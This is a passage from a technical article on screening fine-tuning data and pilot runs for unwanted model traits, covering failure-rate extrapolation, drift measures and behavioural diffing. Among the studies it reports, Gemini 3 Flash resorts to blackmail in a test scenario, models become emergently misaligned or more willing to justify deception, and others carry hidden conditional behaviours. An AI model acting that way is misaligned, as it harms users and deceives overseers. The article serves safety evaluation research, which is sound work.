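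Goodfire warns that amplified answers show what can happen, not how often it does. To recover the true rate, Reichherzer and colleagues use the fact that the logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line as $\alpha$ grows. They measure the rate $P_*$ at a strength $\alpha_*$ where failures are common, and compute the slope $s_*$ of the line from the token probabilities of the failures they find. Extending the line back to the model without amplification gives

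$$\hat{P}(0) = P_*\, e^{-\alpha_* s_*}$$

In their coding example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at $\alpha_* = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimate for $\alpha = 0$ would be 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000. They tested the method on 41 cases with known rates, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the known rate. All 41 cases were short coding tasks for Qwen3-8B, and the fine-tuning had made failures rarer. For a harmful dataset, one would run the formula in the other direction.

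Other methods may offer similar savings. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviour by mixing its logits with those of a less safe variant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and corrects for their higher failure rate. This method needs about 500 samples to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

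All these estimates need a definition of failure, so an open-ended search has to come first. That search can miss failures because amplification changes which ones occur, as well as how many. In two of the coding cases, none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote appeared among the amplified model's failures. An amplified pilot is a good way to find some rare behaviours, but a clean result does not rule out others.

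### Why testing parts of a dataset separately can mislead

When a training set combines data from several sources, it seems natural to run a pilot on each new part by itself. This often makes an effect easier to see, because the other data no longer dilutes it. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect.

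In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that some examples had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone, but changed its behaviour once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The change appeared mainly in response to a cue that was present in the first set of examples and absent from the clean ones. With outdated bird names, the share of answers in a nineteenth-century persona rose from 8% to 72% when the cue was present. With examples of cheating on tasks, misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16%. The researchers also found the effect in a small image classifier.

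Their explanation uses ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Imagine that the model can attribute a trait to the task or to the cue:

$$\text{trait} \approx w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{cue}}\,x_{\text{cue}}$$

In the first set of examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so either one could predict the trait. The task is a much larger feature of the text than the cue, so a small $w_{\text{task}}$ is enough to fit the data, and the penalty leads the model to associate the trait with the task. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, where the task is absent. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so adding them forces the model to associate the trait with the cue instead. The trait then appears in any conversation that contains the cue.

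The regression reproduces the general pattern of the results, including the finding that unrelated data helps much less than closely matched data. It does not explain why enough of the original examples can sometimes produce the effect alone, and Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis. Apart from the image classifier, their experiments used two small language models and data they built for the purpose, so it is hard to say how often the effect occurs by accident.

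They do describe one way this could happen. Some developers train a student model on the answers of several specialised teacher models. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, that teacher's subject could act as the cue and the other teachers' answers as the clean data. The student might then show the trait only when asked about that subject.

A pilot should therefore include a run on the full mixture as well as runs on its parts. A small random sample of the mixture preserves the proportions but can miss an effect that the full mixture would produce. Clarke and colleagues found that the same proportion of problematic examples could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one, because the effect requires a minimum number of such examples.

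### Replacing the answers instead of dropping the prompts

When a pilot reveals an unwanted trait, developers can remove the responsible examples or replace the answers in them, then train again. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) reports that removing the examples often works surprisingly poorly, and that replacing the answers can work better.

The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and it expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. To find the source of these traits, they fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, Ai2's open model. They used the same prompts in every run but varied the teacher that wrote the answers.

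The model still showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Results with answers from two more teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also supported the conclusion that the answers mattered more than the prompts for these two traits.

The researchers then looked for small groups of prompts that made the difference. For date confusion, it was the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. They changed only these prompts and left the rest of the data alone:

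| Answers to the other prompts | Change to the selected prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Use Olmo's answers | The trait disappears |
| Gemini | Drop the prompts | Almost no effect |
| Olmo | Use Gemini's answers | The trait appears |
| Olmo | Drop the prompts | Almost no effect |

This may be because dropping the prompts leaves a gap in the training data, which the model fills with similar behaviour learned from the remaining Gemini answers. Replacing the answers shows it what to do instead. The researchers don't know whether the trait returns because mild examples escape the filter or because the remaining answers still suggest the same overall character. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters.

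The result for blackmail is less clear than the result for date confusion. Almost every replacement the researchers tried affected it, including one that used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so it may have rarely blackmailed partly because it lacked the ability. Lack of ability explains less of the result for Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than in the other runs but took it least often.

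A useful control for a pilot is a second run trained on the same prompts with another teacher's answers. If the trait disappears, the original answers probably caused it, and the developer can use the new answers instead. This control would have missed the source of the third trait, negative emotion. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own training prompts to Olmo's, but with Olmo's prompts it stayed at about the same level whichever teacher wrote the answers.

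## Measuring how far a model has moved

A pilot run leaves the developer with two models, one from before training and one from after. The simplest way to compare them is with a single number, called drift, that measures the distance between them. Nobody has to name a trait or read any answers to compute drift, so a developer can do it for hundreds of datasets.

### Four measures of drift

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give each possible next token. If the original model gives token $u$ the probability $p(u)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $q(u)$, the divergence is

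$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_u p(u)\,\ln\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

It is zero if the models agree on every token and positive otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer can begin in only three ways, and that a developer fine-tunes the same model on two datasets:

| Answer begins with | Original | After dataset A | After dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.100 |
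| A bullet point | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.899 |
| A threat | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

For dataset A, the three terms are $0.899\ln(0.899/0.890) = 0.0090$, zero, and $0.001\ln(0.001/0.010) = -0.0023$, which add up to 0.0067. For dataset B, the sum is 1.75. B's score is about 260 times as high as A's, although B only taught the model to use bullet points and A made threats ten times as common.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doubles the score for dataset A, to 0.014, and the difference can be larger over whole answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a threatening answer from one in a billion to 1%, this adds about 0.01 to the divergence weighted by the original model's probabilities and about 0.15 to the one weighted by the fine-tuned model's. A screen for new behaviour should probably use the second version, which averages over answers that the fine-tuned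 model writes.

Perplexity measures how badly a model $M$ predicts a fixed text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(M) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_M(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *TuneAhead* (2026) computes the original model's perplexity on the training data as a sign of how unfamiliar the data is. Drift can be measured as the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' perplexities on the same text. If the original model wrote the text, the rise in log perplexity equals, on average, the KL divergence per token. On other text, the fine-tuned model may predict some passages better and others worse, and these changes can cancel out.

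The third measure uses activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the last token of each. With $\bar{h}_0$ for the average before training and $\bar{h}_1$ for the average after, the drift is

$$\frac{\lVert \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_0 \rVert}{\lVert \bar{h}_0 \rVert}$$

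The division makes models comparable, since the typical size of activations differed about 80-fold among the models in the study. Opposite shifts on different prompts can cancel here too, because the averaging comes first.

The size of the weight change requires no prompts at all. If $\Delta W$ is the change in one of the model's parameter matrices, its Frobenius norm is

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

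and one combines the norms across layers. In low-rank training, $\Delta W$ is a scaled product of two small matrices, so this takes almost no computing.

### Drift and harm

One way to compare these measures is by how well they predict forgetting, the loss of skills a model had before fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Activation changes explained 52% to 55%, and weight changes 34% to 58%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

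Other studies find a weaker link. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and lost skills was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in lost skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one of its two tasks, more divergence often went with less forgetting, though each comparison had only six data points.

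Nghiem and colleagues tested whether models acquired a harmful disposition, which is different from forgetting, by fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets. Within each model, the dangerous runs tended to move furthest. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the model in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed. But of two Llama runs that moved equally far, the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

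The researchers measured that distance along the main axis of change in a space of seven named traits, including honesty and power-seeking. The full set of seven numbers distinguished the two runs. On datasets not used for fitting, a monitor built on all seven missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It did better than monitors that used a single drift number, but it requires a list of named traits.

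*Safety Anchor* (2026) also finds that the size of a model's internal drift is a poor guide to its safety, and that harmless training can cause more drift than harmful training.

A very small drift does guarantee something. *TMS* (2026) gives a bound for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer contains a threat:

$$\left|\text{average score after} - \text{average score before}\right| \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(x)}\right]$$

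Here $D_{\text{KL}}(x)$ is the divergence over whole answers to prompt $x$, weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities. For dataset A, the bound allows threats to rise by up to 17 percentage points, but they rose by only 0.9. To rule out a rise of one point, the divergence would have to be below $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$ on every prompt. A fine-tune that taught the model anything noticeable would probably exceed that. The bound also covers only the kinds of prompts that went into the average.

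### From a raw number to an anomaly score

Two measurements of an unchanged model can differ by chance. To detect unannounced changes in commercial models, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same prompt to two services many times and records the probabilities of the first token. A statistical test then shows whether the services differ by more than chance would explain. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, includes a similar check for behavioural tests: two samples of answers from the same model should show no difference.

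For a screen, this is only a first step, and the control runs supply the comparison that matters. If the pilot has drift $D$, and the controls have average drift $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the anomaly score is

$$z = \frac{D - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the controls have an average drift of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A pilot with a drift of 0.29 is three standard deviations above that average, so its score is 3. The score that should trigger an alarm is a separate choice.

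The controls need to match the pilot's subject, format and training recipe. If the pilot's training answers are all bullet points and the controls' are prose, the formatting alone could produce a high score. The recipe alone can also make a large difference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that the direction of activations changed by about 11% on average after ordinary fine-tuning, but by about 5% after self-distillation, which uses the model's own outputs as a guide.

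Drift should be measured on prompts unrelated to the training subject. Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task, which suits their purpose, but with a coding dataset, such prompts would mostly show that the model had learned the coding it was trained on. Nghiem and colleagues used neutral prompts that include technical, emotional and casual questions and don't mention the traits.

Averaging over varied prompts can hide a narrow change, because a change confined to one prompt in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its size to the average. Behavioural scores have the same problem. In a preliminary test of seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found shifts in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight, although the overall score did not change. It therefore makes sense to record the drift for each prompt separately and compare it with the controls' drift on the same prompt.

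If a model reasons before it answers, a developer should measure drift with reasoning both on and off, because drift computed from final answers alone could miss a change in the model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone. But its activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers once Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

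### Finding the moment of change

If the developer saves checkpoints during the pilot, drift can also show when the model changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to locate abrupt changes such as boiling. For each moment $T^*$ in training, they pool the $L$ checkpoints before it and the $L$ checkpoints after it, and compute how much the two pools' outputs differ:

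$$D(T^*) = D\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{T \text{ before}} P_T,\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{T \text{ after}} P_T\right]$$

$P_T$ is the probability distribution over the answers that checkpoint $T$ gives to a prompt. The preferred measure, $D$, is 0 if an answer gives no clue about which pool it came from, and 1 if it always reveals the pool. A peak in $D$ marks a sudden change, and researchers don't have to specify beforehand what kind of change to look for.

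The method works for anything one can vary gradually, not only training time. When the researchers asked a Mistral model whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number, $D$ peaked at 42, as expected. But $D$ can also peak at real changes that are of no use to a safety team. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models (a family of open research models) showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two.

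Arnold and colleagues also followed Pythia through its original training. The outputs changed fastest at the start and again around the 80th checkpoint, when the weights in one layer also changed abruptly. Very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", showed clearer peaks than excerpts from web pages. Some of those peaks were blips, where the output changed at one checkpoint and then almost changed back. A larger $L$ smooths out such blips.

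Fine-tuning also provides the gradient norm without extra computation. This norm measures how strongly the training examples push on the model's weights at each step. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The norm spiked at both switches, so a spike indicates that the kind of data has changed, whether or not the new data is harmful. The norm was lower during the safe phase, which the paper interprets as a possible sign that models resist misalignment. It may also have been lower because safe advice is closer to what the model would already have written.

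Emergent misalignment tends to appear late, so a peak in drift may not coincide with it. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, while its alignment was still close to the secure-code control's. Its alignment then fell sharply. If learning the coding skill accounts for most of the drift, much of the drift would come before the misalignment, which may not produce a visible peak.

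*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) looked for an earlier warning by testing Qwen2.5-7B every two training steps for two named traits, fabrication and malice. When the model was trained on flawed medical data, fabrication rose first. The paper reports a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, but this conflicts with its report that malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16, the seventh or eighth checkpoint. With flawed mathematics data, fabrication rose but malice stayed near zero, so treating fabrication as a warning of malice would have produced a false alarm.

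A model's output can change suddenly even when the model itself changes gradually. If only two words are possible and the first word's logit exceeds the second's by $\zeta$, the first word's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\zeta})$. As $\zeta$ rises from −4 to −2, that probability goes from 2% to 12%, and as $\zeta$ rises from −2 to 2, it goes from 12% to 88%. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, saw such jumps while training five models to prefer one near-synonym over another, such as "shame" over "guilt". The jumps persisted when the vectors representing the words were held fixed, so the researchers attribute them to the step that turns logits into probabilities, though they tested only ten sentences.

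### Predicting scores from random directions

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked whether directions without any meaning could predict where a fine-tuned model would go wrong. They took the activations $a_i$ for each test question $i$ from a model before the harmful fine-tuning, and projected them onto 150 random directions $d_j$:

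$$f_{ij} = (a_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

They then fitted a Lasso regression, which drops inputs that contribute little, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation. When they shuffled the scores among the questions, it explained none of the variation. The regression's typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with about 24 to 27 points for always guessing the average.

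Random directions probably work because 150 of them preserve much of the information about what a question is about, and the regression learns which kinds of questions get harmful answers. The regression does not predict which datasets are harmful, and it can be fitted only after someone has fine-tuned the model and had a judge grade its answers for harmlessness, which is a named trait. A developer could still grade a few hundred answers and use the regression to choose which of several thousand other questions to test next. Nghiem and colleagues found that random directions were worse than their seven named ones at recognising dangerous checkpoints.

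The same workshop paper found that misalignment usually grows as the model's error on the narrow training data falls. At the same error, changing the learning rate schedule made little difference to misalignment. A fair control should therefore have learned its own data about as thoroughly as the pilot has.

### Small gaps that hide many differences

Two models can have nearly the same perplexity and still differ in many specific ways. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents a tool that finds such differences. For each of about 80 million words, the tool combines 768 numbers that describe the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from these records. The tool keeps a feature only if the models' probabilities clearly differ on the words that feature picks out, and a language model describes what those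 words have in common.

The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Base Llama and OLMo models of the same size had the smallest perplexity gaps in the study, less than 0.1, but comparing them produced the most distinguishing features. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and some web code. Llama 2 7B and its chat version had the largest gap, with perplexities of 9.9 for the base model and 13.9 for the chat version, but fewer features. The tool found 26 features for this pair, 17 of them for contexts in which the chat version predicted better despite its worse overall perplexity.

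Some of these features also appeared in text that the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight strings that they expected one model to produce more often than the other, and six of these predictions were correct. The number of features is a rough measure, because it depends on the tool's cut-offs and on which descriptions the researchers considered coherent.

### Ranking datasets for closer study

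A developer with fifty datasets and time to study five could reasonably start with the five highest anomaly scores. One of those datasets may have taught the model only to use bullet points, because the score doesn't show what changed or whether the change is harmful. A low rank doesn't mean a dataset is safe either, since one like dataset A would rank near the bottom. The drift on individual prompts is more informative than the total, because it shows the developer which answers to read first.

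## Comparing the answers of the two models

Drift can rank the answers, but someone still has to read them and say what changed. In behavioural diffing, a language model does this. The developer sends the same broad set of prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and the language model looks for differences that recur across many pairs of answers, without being told which trait to look for. The method only requires querying both models, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

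### From two answers to a tested hypothesis

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had each model answer the same 1,000 prompts once. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

One of their test models was a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Two of its answers show what the pipeline has to work with. The prompt asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco. One answer included the words "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress", and the other gave similar safety advice that would suit any reader. Suppose that the second answer had come from the original model, A, and the first from the fine-tuned model, B. With invented counts, the pipeline would proceed as follows:

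1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly. One remark might be "Model B addresses the reader as a woman."
2. A program replaces the names of the models with a placeholder, so that remarks about the same behaviour end up together whichever model they describe. An embedding model turns each remark into numbers that reflect its meaning, and an algorithm clusters similar remarks. Twenty remarks about a female reader might form one cluster.
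3. Gemini condenses the cluster into a single testable statement, such as "assumes that the user is a woman".
4. The program looks up which model each remark described. If 15 of the 20 described B, the hypothesis is that B does this more than A. The program drops any cluster in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the remarks.
5. A judge sees the hypothesis and a pair of answers in random order. It picks the answer that fits better, or neither. It does this first on the original 1,000 pairs, to remove hypotheses that even those pairs don't support, and then on 500 new prompts.

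The 65% rule protects well against noise only in large clusters. If the two models were identical and the remarks independent, a cluster of ten would pass 34% of the time, and a cluster of 100 about 0.4% of the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from the new prompts, on which Kempf and colleagues compute two scores. If the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times, out of $n$ pairs, then

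$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Suppose the judge picks B's answer 24 times, A's 6 times, and neither 470 times. The frequency is then 6% (30 of 500) and the accuracy is 80% (24 of 30). If the models were identical, the expected accuracy would be 50%, and the judge would pick B's answer 24 or more times out of 30 about once in 1,400 tries.

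An older measure combines the two scores by multiplying the frequency by $(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. A safety team would usually care more about the first.

The pipeline did not find Gemma's assumption about women. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from each model, and both models assumed a woman less than 7% of the time. The 1,000 pairs probably contained at most about four such answers from each model, and the original model was no less likely to write them than the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model did show the assumption when someone asked it what to wear to a wedding.

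### Language models against sparse autoencoders

Jiang and colleagues' method of comparing datasets by their SAE features can also compare two models' answers. The reader, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both sets of answers. A language model then labels the features that differ most and summarises them as hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

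Jiang and colleagues found that this method revealed larger differences than pipelines built only on language models, which used two to eight times as many tokens. It also revealed a side effect that nobody would have put on a list. Developers had fine-tuned the chatbot Vicuna 7B to make LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text. LLaVA-Next's written answers contained stray remarks with words like "everybody" or "nobody". For example, it refused a request for sexual talk in the usual way and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

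Kempf and colleagues compared the SAE method with their own pipeline on three pairs of models and found that the two performed about equally well. These are some of the hypotheses:

| Model | Method | Hypothesis (shortened) | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
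| | Language model | Writes much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| | SAE | Gives harmful or unusual advice as if it were simple or certain | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to assume a female user | Language model | Makes up facts | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| | SAE | Writes repetitive or nonsensical text | 7.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, preview compared with stable version | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% |
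| | SAE | Uses the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables | 9.2% | 95.7% |

The result for Qwen is encouraging, because training on its data is a standard way to cause emergent misalignment, and both methods detected the harmful advice. But the first hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts, so a developer who sorted the list by frequency would first see that the answers were shorter (68 tokens on average, against 496 for the original model). The developer would also have to read those 17 answers to learn whether they were about finance, like the training data, or showed a side effect.

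Three language models also rated how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67, while a hypothesis that the same model fabricates facts scored 3.33. The SAE method's wordier version of the harmful-advice finding scored 4.33. Such ratings seem too sensitive to wording to be used for choosing which hypotheses a person reads.

The methods differ most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses are. On a similar scale from single words (1) to general attitudes (5), the language-model pipeline's hypotheses averaged 3.8 to 4.3 across the three pairs, and the SAE method's averaged 2.4 to 3.5. More abstract hypotheses are usually more useful for a safety screen, though the SAE method found some details that did not appear directly in the pipeline's hypotheses, such as heavier use of mathematical notation in the Gemini preview. A count confirmed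 that the preview used more tables, which rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers, and more equations, which rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues also tried using KL divergence to find the places where the two Gemini versions disagree most. They scored each position in an answer by

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how uncertain each model is about the next token. The division favours places where both models are confident but prefer different tokens. From the highest-scoring positions, each model wrote 20 short continuations for a language model to compare. Most of the differences were matters of formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation, which fits the earlier warning that a large divergence may reflect nothing more than bullet points.

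### Side effects of editing ten facts

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) organises the comparison by topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then has to use this hypothesis to identify which model wrote which answer to new prompts.

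They first tested this on differences they had created. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the test four times per persona, and every time at least one hypothesis described the right persona, even though they counted only prompts written for the other 35. On average, 65% of those prompt groups revealed it. A persona that a model is told to adopt is probably easier to notice than a side effect of training, so this test is more a check that the pipeline works than an estimate of how much it can detect.

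The more interesting test used a Llama 3 8B model with ten facts changed by direct edits to its parameters. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also seemed more willing to justify harm and deception. An ordinary personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of an answer, showed almost no change.

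The finding about deception needs a further test. The hypotheses tend to combine several differences in one long sentence, and a hypothesis can pass even if only one of those differences helps to tell the models apart. The statement about harm and deception comes from a language model's summary of the hypotheses that passed, and Pope and colleagues did not test the summary's claims separately.

### Agents that choose their own questions

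Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have built "diffing agents" that can follow up on suspicious answers, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow. Each agent is a language model that can question two models over at most ten turns. It starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, then writes its own prompts and can ask each model for up to five answers at a time. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical, look for counterexamples to its own hypotheses, and report either one well-supported difference or none. It sees the models' answers but not their reasoning.

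The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and spot-checked the findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne. Differences like these depend on a particular kind of request, so a fixed set of general prompts could easily miss them.

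To measure accuracy, the researchers gave one of two copies of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent got half the marks for describing the behaviour and half for the condition. It got full marks in this example because it reported French replies to prompts of up to about 175 characters. Overall, it was much better at describing behaviours than conditions. It had more trouble when the starting requests never met the condition. In one such test, the instruction was to use British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but the agent reported a difference in how the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?"

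Comparing against a second model helps most when the change is small. In another test, the changed model indented its Python code by two spaces instead of four, or the reverse, whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could question both models reported the change in indentation but not that mentioning an animal triggered it. An agent that saw only the changed model reported that the model named all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby, which may well have been true but had nothing to do with the change.

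Google DeepMind also had the agent compare a model with itself, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. The researchers describe the false-alarm rate as low, but even a low rate adds up over many runs. The agent's instructions include a 5% significance level. If each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 runs would be 92%. The researchers expect the rate to fall substantially if a separate agent checks each hypothesis.

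Comparing a model with itself is also an easier test than comparing it with a fine-tuned version, because when two models do differ, an agent can describe the difference wrongly or add others that don't exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the related task of finding patterns in the behaviour of single models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, at least about 40% of the patterns that each type of agent reported were false, and for some types nearly all were.

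The diffing agent also missed Gemma's assumption about women. It correctly reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and no longer introduced itself as an AI before giving safety advice. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism, because its training had caused many changes that were easier to notice than the intended one. A developer's pilot run will often have the same problem, so the miss still matters for screening. Comparing the pilot with a control run instead of the original model would partly help. If both runs have learned to write short answers, the agent won't see that as a difference and can use its ten turns to look for others.

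### The prompts as a hidden list

Comparing two models' answers doesn't require a list of traits, but it can only find differences that show up on the chosen prompts. Pope and colleagues showed this with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of 135 hypotheses about how it differed from the original passed the test. On prompts about common misconceptions, fewer than one in 15 passed on average. But when the prompts asked the models to complete text about people and other named subjects, ten out of 50 passed. The trained model tended to leave blanks or get people's roles wrong. A developer who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

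Ordinary chat is unlikely to reveal the changes that worry safety researchers most. Users rarely discuss shutting an AI down, and few conversations give the model control of money or a chance to gain power. If one conversation in 1,000 touched on shutdown, a sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about one such prompt, and the clustering step would have nothing to group it with. Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the 50 starting requests and asked it to cover everything users might want. The requests include a haiku about a rainy Monday and a tip on a restaurant bill, but none mentions shutting down an AI or seeking power. The agent can raise these subjects, but its instructions don't suggest them.

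The developer can write prompts about shutdown, money and power, but this brings back the expectations that an open-ended screen is supposed to avoid. Taken far enough, the approach becomes a screen for named traits. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a tool that starts with a behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears and how severe it is.

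A reasonable compromise is to choose the situations in advance but not the behaviours to look for, because it is easier to list important situations than everything a model might do in them. For example, a developer could include 100 varied prompts about shutdown and ask only how the two models' answers differ. The comparison might reveal resistance to shutdown, but also indifference, flattery or a nineteenth-century persona.

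Real use produces situations that no developer thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses OpenAI's reasoning models to search for misbehaviour based on how users respond to it. The method requires a model that is already in use, so it comes too late to screen that model's training data, but a developer can add the conversations it finds to the prompts for the next pilot run.

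### Searching for prompts automatically

Instead of writing prompts, a developer can search for them. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a search tool called SURF that combines simple attributes, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query mentions a scientific subject". They had a language model extract these attributes from the prompts in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. In each round, another language model writes about 360 prompts, each with up to five attributes, and a judge scores the target model's answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they break a written rubric. The highest-scoring examples stay in a pool, and each attribute $a$ gets the weight

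$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of example $j$ in the pool, and the indicator is 1 if attribute $a$ is among the attributes $A_j$ used to write it. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights, so the search moves towards combinations that cause trouble. The researchers usually ran 15 such searches in parallel, because each tended to settle on different kinds of prompts.

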